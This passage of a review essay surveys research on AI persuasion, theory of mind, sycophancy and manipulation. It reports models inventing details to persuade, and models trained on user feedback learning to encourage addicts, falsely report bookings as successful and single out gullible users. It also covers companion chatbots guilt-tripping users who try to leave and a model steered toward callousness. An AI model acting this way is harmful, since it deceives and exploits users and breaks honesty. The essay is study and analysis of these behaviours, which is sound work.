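The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts every time. The part in brackets is the chance that both necessary facts come up among the seven safe ones. P is highest when n is 6, at 0.221 × 0.340, or about 7.5%. The researchers used a rounder 10% as the chance baseline in the first experiment and 7.5% in the later ones.

### A listener immune to charm

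In the first experiment, the target is a simple program called a "rational bot". It answers questions about its information and preferences but never volunteers anything. It treats every effect the persuader discloses as true and chooses the proposal with the highest total, so flattery and rhetoric don't affect its choice.

The 2025 study had 124 people play 202 hidden games and 199 revealed ones. They won 29% of the hidden games. The win rate of o1-preview in that condition was not reliably above chance, but it won 78% of the revealed games, while people won only 22%. Moore and colleagues compared the same human results with about 200 new games by o3 in each condition. These are the percentages of games won in all three of their experiments, with the number of games in brackets:

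| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% (about 200) | 65% (about 200) |
| Rational bot | People | 29% (202) | 22% (199) |
| People playing assigned roles | o3 | 51% (43) | 66% (35) |
| People playing assigned roles | People | 34% (44) | 35% (62) |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% (23) | 94% (18) |
| People with their own values | People | 37% (57) | 54% (48) |

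In one hidden game, o3 began by saying that proposal A would speed up the development of language models and increase public trust. It pressed both points in two more messages before asking whether the bot liked these effects, and the bot answered that it disliked both. Then o3 argued that more trust would bring more scrutiny. That argument might have persuaded a person, but the bot can't change its values.

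This transcript shows a common pattern. In hidden games, o3 averaged 4.7 questions about what the bot knew or liked and 5.3 disclosures, while people averaged 6.1 questions and 2.5 disclosures. The timing of disclosures probably matters as well as their number, because a persuader can't take one back. In the 2025 study, o1-preview disclosed about 2.3 effects in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. People's success rate rose as the conversation went on, but the models' success rates hardly changed however many messages they sent.

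Some people won this game every time, but many never won, and the average player did no better when the target's mental states were shown on the screen. In these revealed games, people still asked 3.4 questions on average, although the screen already showed most of the answers.

### Two kinds of theory of mind, and other explanations

Moore and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing two kinds of theory of mind. Causal theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as causes of what people do, so a persuader who has it can ask what the target would choose after learning about A's speed, and notice that the answer depends on something still unknown. Associative theory of mind links cues directly to behaviour. For example, a persuader with only this kind might have learned that people who mention safety tend to respond to arguments about safety. Planning theory of mind, in their account,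 means using causal theory of mind during an interaction to change another's mental states. They conclude that people have planning theory of mind and that o3 shows no evidence of it.

Success in the revealed condition doesn't refute this conclusion, because a persuader can win the example game by following a simple rule: mention what the target likes about A and dislikes about C, and leave out B. Following this rule takes little understanding of how beliefs cause choices, but the persuader still has to use what the target knows and likes. o3's 65% is therefore good evidence that the model can fit its message to a listener's mental states when it is told what they are.

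The researchers acknowledge several possible explanations for the failure in the hidden condition. Poor memory is unlikely, since the revealed condition gives the persuader at least as many facts to handle. GPT-4o may have made errors when sorting messages into questions and disclosures. A person checked 74 messages and found that GPT-4o had missed 8 of 34 disclosures but had identified questions correctly in 95% of messages. Errors of this size are unlikely to explain the gap between 6% and 65%.

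The bot's behaviour may have put o3 at a particular disadvantage, because language models learn from text in which people volunteer relevant information, as they normally do in conversation. Human persuaders also expect people to volunteer such information, but they adapted to the bot better.

A more serious possibility is that o3 is bad at gathering information of any kind before it acts. A persuader can win a revealed game with one message, but in a hidden game it must ask questions first and then choose what to disclose. A model with this weakness might make the same mistake with a broken boiler, recommending a repair before asking what was wrong.

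The 2025 study has some evidence on this from variants of the hidden game. A hint that the persuader might want to ask about preferences did not improve the models' performance. o1-preview won 60% of games when it first saw an example of a successful one. It won 80%, about as often as in revealed games, when each turn gave it only an explicit choice between asking and disclosing. The researchers ran only 20 games of each variant, so the true rate behind the 80% could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Even so, o1-preview could apparently find out the target's mental states and use them once the game made asking an obvious move. Models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o, also asked more questions in these variants but did not win more often.

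These results suggest that a model can be good at one part of planning theory of mind and poor at the other. Unless prompted, the reasoning models were poor at finding out what someone thinks, but they were better than people at working out what to do about it. GPT-4o was poor at both. Sohail and colleagues' games similarly showed that prompting a model to think about the other player can change how it plays.

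Slater and colleagues' simulated rooms mostly test the second part. The characters go where the model sends them and believe what they see, so the model can work out their beliefs without asking anyone. GPT-5 achieved about 80% of the goals in these rooms, more than the 40 human participants did. This is evidence against a general inability to plan how to change other people's beliefs. But GPT-5's success varied more than people's between settings such as a wedding and a military base. For 74 of the 440 goals involving false beliefs, it also achieved the goal but answered questions about a matching story incorrectly, so success at acting on beliefs doesn't always come with success at answering questions about them.

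Failing to ask questions before responding would also harm supportive conversations, and the clinicians in Iftikhar and colleagues' study saw this failure in models acting as counsellors. But that study used different models, and a general tendency to answer too soon could explain both results without any shared weakness in theory of mind.

### Human listeners

In the second experiment, people replaced the bot. The researchers gave them preferences to adopt and paid them a bonus for choosing the proposal that best matched those preferences. In the third, the targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey, so a persuader could also succeed by changing what the target cared about.

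o3 was no longer at a disadvantage in the hidden condition when it played against people. It won 51% of hidden games in the second experiment while asking only 0.4 questions per game. Human targets disclosed about as much as the bot had, although persuaders asked them far fewer questions, so people seem to have volunteered information that the bot would not have disclosed unprompted.

The number of usable games was small. In the second experiment, the researchers ran 413 games and kept 184, after dropping 47 that were unfinished and 182 in which the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned values. In the third, they ran 422 and kept 146, after dropping 52 unfinished games and 224 with mismatched first choices. They dropped 78% of o3's finished games in the revealed condition because of mismatches, so the 94% success rate in the table represents 17 wins in 18 games. Targets made their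 first choice before reading any messages, so the persuaders can't have caused the mismatches, but the remaining games may involve unusually attentive or consistent targets.

The researchers repeated their analysis with the mismatched games included and also applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study tests several hypotheses. The main differences hold up to varying degrees:

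- **Rational bot.** People's lead in hidden games and o3's lead in revealed games both survive the correction.
- **Assigned roles.** The lead of o3 in revealed games (66% against 35%) survives both checks. Its lead in hidden games (51% against 34%) could be due to chance.
- **Own values, revealed.** The lead of o3 (94% against 54%) narrowly misses significance after correction, with a p-value of 0.051, but is clear when the mismatched games are included.
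- **Own values, hidden.** There is no clear difference between 43% and 37% in the main analysis, although o3 does have a reliable lead when the mismatched games are included.
- **The benefit of revealing people's own values to o3.** The rise from 43% to 94% survives correction in the main analysis but is no longer significant with the mismatched games included.

o3 persuaded people in hidden games far more often than random disclosure would have persuaded the bot. It was probably also more persuasive than ordinary online participants when it knew what the target wanted. The evidence that knowing this made o3 itself more persuasive with people is weaker than the jump from 43% to 94% suggests.

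### Whether persuasion needs planning theory of mind

Moore and colleagues conclude that models can persuade people without planning theory of mind. They conclude this because o3 failed to find out the bot's mental states but later succeeded with people. However, o3 may still be able to use planning theory of mind with people, because they often say what they want and o3 could plan well from that information.

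The researchers calculated whether the facts disclosed in each game would also have persuaded the bot, to find out how the persuaders had won. When targets played assigned roles, o3 won 51% of hidden games and human persuaders won 34%, but each would have persuaded the bot in only 2%. If the persuaders had won mainly by finding the right facts to disclose, those facts should have persuaded the bot far more often.

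The targets made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games, an equally good one in another 20%, and one that was better for them in the remaining 19%, so they weren't simply being foolish. Part of the gap comes from the bot's rule of keeping its first choice in a tie. A person can go along with the persuader when the options are equally good, which makes the bot a harder test of persuasion than most people would be.

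This comparison considerably supports the researchers' conclusion. Most successful persuasion in the game did not depend on choosing exactly the facts that fit the target's beliefs and values. Human persuaders also mostly succeeded without doing this, although some had shown with the bot that they could. A high success rate with people is therefore poor evidence that a model has planning theory of mind.

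Theory of mind may still have played a part. A persuader can also win by changing what the target values, and working out how to reframe the issue so that it appeals to that person may require a good deal of theory of mind. The bot ignores all such attempts, so replaying a game with it can't distinguish a well-aimed appeal to someone's values from a stock phrase.

There are also signs that o3 used information about people when it had it. In revealed games with assigned roles, its disclosures would have persuaded the bot 17% of the time, compared with 2% in hidden games. These figures amount to about six games out of 35 and one out of 43, so they are only suggestive. Human persuaders' disclosures in revealed games would never have persuaded the bot. In one transcript from the third experiment, a target told o3 that the health of the oceans mattered most to her, and o3 immediately recast its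 case around reefs and biodiversity. (The target's sex is not recorded.)

 

Some of o3's success in the same conversation may have come from invented details that made a simple fact sound well researched. Persuaders in the game knew only whether each proposal would raise, lower or not affect an attribute, but o3 supplied a 20% rise in biodiversity, a 2% royalty for local towns and the design of the turbines. Inventing these details would require theory of mind if o3 fitted them to the listener's concern for the oceans, but little if it would have invented them for anyone who asked a question.

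### More claims than a debater can make

Larger experiments on political persuasion suggest that the amount of information models provide is a major cause of their success. Earlier studies, including one of GPT-4 by Salvi and colleagues (2025), had suggested that models could persuade as well as or better than ordinary online participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with much stronger human persuaders. Its four experiments, from October 2025 to May 2026, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

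In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in agreement compared with people who had chatted about something non-political. The models had instructions to persuade by providing information. These are the results for each group of human persuaders:

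| Human persuaders | Points gained by humans | Models' lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation. During coaching, they could practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. After the coaching, they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

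The researchers then limited the models to about 55 words and 92 seconds per message, close to the debaters' averages of 54 words and about 95 seconds. Without these limits, the models had averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. With them, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims the models made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

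Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This figure is based on group averages, so the number of claims may not account for as much of the variation between individual conversations. The restriction also changed length, speed and number of claims together, and slower replies gave participants more time to think of objections. But in an analysis of both claims and words, the number of claims was more strongly related to persuasion, and adjusting for it left no clear difference between human and AI persuaders.

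Whether the claims were true seemed to matter little. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Participants can't properly weigh claims that arrive faster than they can check them, particularly if some are false, so persuasion through facts and reasons can be less rational than it sounds.

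In MindGames, by contrast, persuaders who disclosed more were not reliably more successful with human targets, and in the second experiment longer messages were associated with less success after controlling for the type of persuader. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded in the third experiment by flooding people with information, but these results give that idea little support. The two studies measure information differently, however. MindGames counts only disclosures about one of nine effects, which would exclude the invented royalty and turbine design, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues counted any checkable claim.

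Moore and colleagues also expect people to do better than o3 at persuading listeners who think carefully, because tailored arguments should then matter more. The MindGames experiments did not test this. If careful thought makes new opinions last longer, the models' effects in the political experiments should have faded faster than people's. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Both effects had mostly faded, but the models retained at least as large a share of theirs as people did.

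Information density probably does not fully explain how models get people to act. The 2026 study cites earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. For their own donation experiment, the researchers instead told Claude Opus 4.6 to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave about 21p more after talking to the model and 7p more after talking to a professional canvasser. That difference had also disappeared when the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later.

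### What personalisation adds

If models persuade partly by working out what an individual thinks, information about that individual should make them more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training models specifically to persuade increased their effect by up to 51%, which would turn a shift of 8 points into one of about 12. Changing the prompt increased it by up to 27%. Both mattered more than personalisation or making the model larger.

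The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Developers used these methods to increase persuasion, but training on users' feedback can teach models to manipulate even when no one intends it.

The modest role of personalisation seems to conflict with MindGames, where knowing the target's mental states raised o3's success with the bot from 6% to 65%. One reason for the difference is that MindGames assigned the bot's values at random. The bot might dislike public trust or better student achievement, so an argument that appeals to most people could easily fail. Real people's preferences are more predictable, so someone arguing for cleaner seas can usually assume that the listener doesn't want pollution.

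Extra arguments also do less harm in ordinary conversation than in MindGames, where one fact too many can lose the game. A voter who doesn't care about a policy's effect on house prices may just ignore that point and respond to the next one. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making more claims may raise the chance that one of them convinces the listener, although their data can't distinguish this from other explanations.

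Making more claims could substitute for knowing the listener. Suppose each claim independently has a 5% chance of persuading a particular person. The chance that at least one of n claims succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 46% for 12 claims and 85% for 37. If personalisation doubled each claim's chance to 10%, these figures would rise to 72% and 98%, a gain of 26 percentage points for 12 claims but only 13 for 37. These probabilities are invented, and real claims overlap, but the calculation shows why a fast model might gain less from personalisation than a slow human persuader.

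Knowing someone's traits also differs from knowing what they believe. In the revealed condition of MindGames, the persuader knows exactly which facts the target lacks and which outcomes it wants. A small benefit from knowing traits therefore doesn't show that knowing beliefs would help just as little.

The 2026 experiments don't show how much the models adapted to each person, because they compared fast models with slow ones but did not vary how much the models knew about the participant. The models' lead over human persuaders was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, which might be because general arguments work on nearly everyone. But conversations typically lasted six turns, so the models could have learned about participants during them.

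Researchers can also study this with a persuader trained to model its opponent, such as ToMAP (2025). Comparing it with a copy that receives the same amount of persuasion training but no information about the opponent would help show whether that information matters. A gain over an untrained model could come from better arguments that would work on anyone. Giving the persuader a false account of the opponent's beliefs would be a stronger test. If it uses that account, its arguments should become less effective.

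How much a persuader writes also affects how well people feel it understands them. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length and speed of the models' replies, participants' ratings of feeling understood fell by 6.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings of argument strength and of how much participants had learned fell further, by about 11.8 points each. The models themselves stayed the same and kept whatever ability they had to infer what participants thought. A comparison of many models could therefore find that the more persuasive ones also seem more empathetic just because they write more, even if their theory of mind is no better.

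## How training for approval turns reading users into flattery and manipulation

A model can learn to flatter or manipulate people without anyone asking it to. When developers fine-tune a model on people's ratings of its replies, the ratings become a reward, a number that training is meant to raise. The raters are usually paid annotators, but developers are increasingly interested in feedback from users, such as thumbs-up clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only what pleases annotators on average. But users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, so a model can learn to please each of them differently.

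### Two kinds of user

Take the man who asked a chatbot whether to leave his sister Helen out of his wedding. Suppose that some users with a problem like his want an outside view, while others want somebody to take their side. A candid reply says that Helen may not have known his job loss was a secret. A flattering reply says that she humiliated him and doesn't deserve an invitation. These are invented probabilities that each kind of user clicks thumbs-up:

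| User | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wants an outside view | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Wants support | 0.3 | 0.9 |

A model that can't tell these users apart has to treat them all alike. If q is the share of users who want support, candour earns an average of 0.8 − 0.5q and flattery earns 0.4 + 0.5q, so candour pays better as long as q is below 40%. A model that can tell them apart gives each user the preferred reply and earns 0.8 + 0.1q:

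| Share who want support | Candid to everyone | Flattering to everyone | Preferred reply for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.802 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Training for approval can produce flattery in two ways. If enough users want support, a model gets more approval by flattering everyone than by being candid with everyone, and it needs no information about any of them. If few users want support, flattery increases approval only when the model can identify them. This second kind of flattery depends on reading users, so only it is relevant to whether empathy and manipulation share a basis.

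The model doesn't have to be certain about a user. If it puts the probability that this user wants support at r, flattery has the higher expected reward when

0.9r + 0.4(1 − r) > 0.3r + 0.8(1 − r)

which is true when r is above 0.4. But if only 2% of users want support, a clue has to be about 33 times as common among them as among everyone else to raise r that far. An open plea for permission might be that informative, while a sad tone probably isn't.

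### Learning to find gullible users

Williams and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to target users in this way. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In most settings, another copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, the researchers used the best-rated sixteenth as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, fine-tuned the model on both, and started again with the updated model. The conversations began from about 128,000 different situations in four settings:

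- **Therapy.** Users felt a strong urge to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing, and gave high ratings to encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** A booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of making it.
- **Risky decisions.** Users were undecided about something like gambling for the first time. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks.
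- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds when every user rewarded them. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

In a second experiment, they mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Some rated encouragement highly, and others gave high ratings only to good advice. Background notes with each conversation described the first group as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the second as independent. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

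When 2% of users want support, average approval in the example rises by only 0.012. That small gain can still matter, because approval from each of those users rises by 0.6 however rare they are, and the model can change its replies to them without changing its replies to anyone else.

In one pair of test conversations, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether a small dose would get him through the working week. A small difference in the model's notes about him changed its answer. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take the dose. When they described him as willing to examine what his addiction was doing to his family, it urged him not to, and its written reasoning referred to his family. The same model used notes about a user to exploit him in one conversation and to help him in the other. It did not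 otherwise read him very well, since the harmful reply got his job wrong and praised him as an amazing taxi driver.

Before writing that reply, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back. Williams and colleagues warn that written reasoning, even when it looks like a plan as it does here, may not reflect what produces an answer. They had also used an extreme prompt that made the model repeatedly generate questions about its own motives.

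### How much the model has to know

The word "gullible" is close to an instruction about whom to exploit, so Williams and colleagues replaced it with an arbitrary clue. Users who liked red rewarded encouragement and users who liked blue didn't. The model learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gullible ones. Liking red isn't evidence of what somebody believes or fears, so the model needed only a label and a rule about how to treat people who have it to exploit these users.

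In other versions, the researchers removed the notes, so the model had to infer the kind of user from the conversation alone. When the opening messages gave only faint hints, the model struggled to distinguish the two kinds of user from a single message but had no trouble after a second exchange. When the opening messages were identical and only later messages could reveal the difference, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

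This is reasonable evidence that a model can learn to infer from conversation how a user will respond to encouragement. It is weaker evidence that the model works out what the user thinks, because a language model wrote the users' messages and may have given exploitable users easily recognised phrases.

### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could give developers false confidence. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as before training, as expected if it behaves badly only when particular clues are present.

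They also had GPT-4o-mini screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the therapy setting, screening removed most of the openly harmful replies, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, screening stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. The screening model missed much of this, although its instructions explicitly classed hiding an error from the user as deception.

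### Simulated users and real ones

Some of these settings are unrealistic, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. Booking tools don't always fail, and people who take up gambling don't reliably enjoy it. A language model playing a gullible user may also reward flattery more consistently than any person would. In the main experiment where 2% of users were exploitable, the notes clearly identified each user's type. Clues about real users are noisier, and the calculation above suggests that noisy clues make a small minority much harder to target.

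Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter if even a small share of real users reward harmful replies. That seems plausible, and some companies do train on users' reactions. They note that two of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful occurred on some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests a link, but companies that haven't disclosed their methods may do the same, and two cases can't show what caused the behaviour. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, from the same year, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real people about whether their answers were correct.

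Later evidence comes from models already in use. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after complaints that the model had become too sycophantic. That year, researchers also began to measure how often chatbots take users' side and how this affects people.

### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call social sycophancy, affirming a user's actions or self-image as well as their claims. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers that she did what was right for her, it flatters her while contradicting her claim.

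The researchers tested 11 models on three collections of text. On 3,027 requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. In 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), says the tests took place between March and August 2025 and lists the models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

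The first two percentages leave out replies that took no explicit position, so for a typical model they cover only 885 of the advice requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 potentially harmful actions. On the Reddit posts, the models had to give an immediate verdict with no explanation. Every author in that set was in the wrong, so a model that answered at random would also have sided with about half of them.

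The effects on people are better established. In two experiments, participants imagined being in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In a third, they spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. This is how participants who got support differed from those who got criticism:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
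|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Making amends included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

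Participants also preferred the flattering chatbot. In the live chats, they rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted its competence 8% more and its morality 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Participants often described flattering models as objective or honest.

However, the researchers had instructed the critical version of GPT-4o to treat whatever the user had done as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, and the approving version to treat it as reasonable and morally acceptable. Participants may have preferred the approving version partly because it didn't condemn them. Some of the difference in willingness to make amends may have arisen because the critical one made people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. The study had no neutral version for comparison because people often took neutral replies as approval.

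Even so, the ratings suggest that real users would reward flattery, as Williams's simulated ones did. A model also may not need to choose whom to flatter, since none of the personal traits that Cheng and colleagues measured clearly changed how much flattery raised these ratings. If most people who describe a quarrel want support, a model that can't tell users apart gets the most approval by flattering all of them. The flattering chatbot in the live experiment had one fixed instruction for everybody, and it still changed how people judged their own conflicts.

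Its replies also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often than the critical chatbot's did. In Helen's case, flattery would be easier to write than good advice because the model could ignore her side of the story.

### Warmth, sadness and false beliefs

Flattery can also come from training that doesn't reward approval. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in the style of a close and supportive friend, and told it to leave the facts unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models on these rewrites, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

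The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. When the user expressed sadness, it was 11.9 points, compared with 6.8 for plain questions. The abstract reports a larger increase in errors, of 10 to 30 points, and Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) announced the version published in *Nature* with the claim that warmer chatbots were "up to 30% less accurate". Both figures are well above the average in the 2025 version's main analysis.

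Fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the errors. When the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. All but the smallest of the warm models also did about as well as before on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't generally become less capable. One possible explanation is that the warm replies used in training acknowledged and validated users' feelings, and the models learned to validate users' claims too. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty may already conflict in the text people write, or that human raters had previously rewarded warmth over accuracy.

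Sadness widened the gap, but anger and happiness did not reliably do so, so the warm models weren't just reacting to any personal remark. The users said outright how they felt, though, so the models didn't have to infer anything, and the effect doesn't show that they use a picture of the user's state of mind. They may have learned that people seldom correct someone who is sad.

### Appeals at the moment of goodbye

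Companion apps have a commercial reason to keep people talking, and some of their chatbots make it harder to leave when a user says goodbye. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had a GPT model pose as a human user on six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. After the chatbot's fourth reply, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 responses from each app, and two people sorted the manipulative ones into six types. In one type, the chatbot implied that being left would hurt it. In others, it pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye.

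These appeals exploit most people's feeling that it is rude to walk away from someone who is upset. They can work even when the chatbot knows little about the user, and after four replies it could hardly have known much. An app's developer could also have written such behaviour into a character's instructions, so the responses don't show that training for approval produced them. A better test would vary the user's reason for leaving. A chatbot that reads its users should make a different appeal to a woman who has to collect her son from school than to one who is bored.

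### In defence of warmth

Warm language doesn't seem harmful in itself. In the first of Cheng's experiments, participants received the same verdicts on whether they were in the wrong, in either a friendly or a machine-like tone. The tone made no reliable difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. This fits with the warmth study if warmth training does harm by changing what a model claims, and not by how a kind tone affects the reader.

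If so, better training data might preserve the warmth without the agreement. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) found that warmth training also made models easier to jailbreak, or talk into producing harmful output. Ibrahim and colleagues had found that their warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so this effect may depend on the test. Cheung and Yang rewrote the training conversations so that disagreeable users got warm, calming replies, which gave the models many examples of staying kind without giving in. They report that this reduced jailbreaks in experiments on four models.

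There is less evidence that warmth or adaptation benefits users. Kadambi and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot more, and considered it more useful, when it showed moderate cognitive empathy. But Cheng's participants also gave higher trust and quality ratings to a chatbot that made them less willing to apologise, so such ratings can't show that users are better off. A stronger example is a 2024 study, cited by Cheng and colleagues, in which conversations with an AI produced a lasting reduction in people's belief in conspiracy theories. It shows that a chatbot can help people by disagreeing with them, though it doesn't separate the effect of warmth or adaptation from that of good arguments.

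Good advice also seems to require adapting to the user. The restaurant owner who was ready to think about his family needed a different conversation from one who would treat anything the chatbot said as permission. Ideally, the chatbot would have been more cautious with the second man.

### One user model or a habit of agreement

A general habit of agreement can explain most of this evidence. Cheng's flattering chatbot followed the same instruction with every user, the companion apps could use stock appeals, and the warm models needed at most to notice that a user had said she was sad. A model with no theory of mind could do all of this, so it isn't evidence for or against the claim that empathy and manipulation have a common basis in theory of mind.

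Williams's experiments are the exception, because there the harm depended on who the user was. The version with favourite colours shows that such targeting doesn't require theory of mind either. The model took longer to learn to exploit users described as gullible than users who liked red. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may at first have made the model more careful, which slowed its discovery that harmful replies earned more reward. If they are right, the model initially responded to a user's gullibility by protecting him, and training then taught it to exploit the same trait.

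Researchers could test this by finding the activations that represent a user's gullibility and suppressing them in both the original model and the retrained one. They have already read and altered models' representations of other user attributes. If the original model uses this representation to protect gullible users and the retrained model uses it to exploit them, suppressing it should reduce both behaviors.

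## Whether the helpful and harmful uses can be separated

Training for approval apparently taught one model to exploit gullible users whom it had at first treated with care. Developers would like to do the reverse, and stop a model from exploiting people without making it worse at understanding them. They could try this in three places:

- They could remove whatever part of theory of mind manipulation needs and good advice doesn't.
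- They could change the model's disposition, meaning what it tends to do with its inferences about people.
- They could restrict the conditions of use, such as what data the model has about a user, how long it remembers them and what purposes they may serve.

It would be hard to remove only the harmful part of the ability, because the caring and exploitative replies in the example of the quarrel with Ruth start from the same inferences. The caring reply also requires planning theory of mind, since it too is meant to change what the user believes. Changing the model's disposition looks more promising, and researchers have begun to test this directly.

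### Making a model more callous

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) tried to give Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a darker disposition without retraining it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many "features", each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. Strengthening a feature while the model runs is a form of steering.

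To find suitable features, the researchers took 140 statements from questionnaires that measure the Dark Triad (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). The model explained its view of each statement twice, once as a manipulative and entitled person and once as a kind and honest one. They then picked the three features that best distinguished the first set of answers from the second. The features' labels were "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

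They ran the steered model five times on each of five sets of questions. One was an empathy questionnaire scored from 1 to 5:

| Condition | Cognitive empathy | Concern for others | Callousness | Enjoyment of others' suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.92 | 5.00 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| Half-strength steering | 3.67 | 4.57 | 2.53 | 1.47 |
| Full-strength steering | 3.50 | 4.00 | 3.73 | 2.33 |
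| Steering the opposite way | 4.42 | 5.00 | 2.10 | 1.17 |
| Machiavellian prompt, no steering | 4.27 | 1.83 | 5.00 | 4.42 |

At full strength, callousness rose by 1.96 points and cognitive empathy fell by only 0.42. The model also gave darker answers about what it would do in twelve everyday situations, with the average rising from 1.38 to 2.15 on another five-point scale. Its stated willingness to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage rose from 2 to 4, as did its willingness to claim credit for a team's work. Its answers to two questions about deception did not change, and neither did its choices in a separate lying task.

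Berg and Lulla compare this with the human Dark Triad pattern, in which people understand others' feelings but don't share them. They conclude that exploitation and deception may depend on separate pathways in the model. If they are right, developers might be able to reduce a model's tendency to exploit people while keeping its ability to understand them.

### What the scores measure

The cognitive empathy score comes from a questionnaire about how well the respondent recognises emotions, so it doesn't show that the steered model still understood people. As with other empathy questionnaires, a prompt can change the answers without changing the ability, and the Machiavellian prompt raised this score from 3.92 to 4.27.

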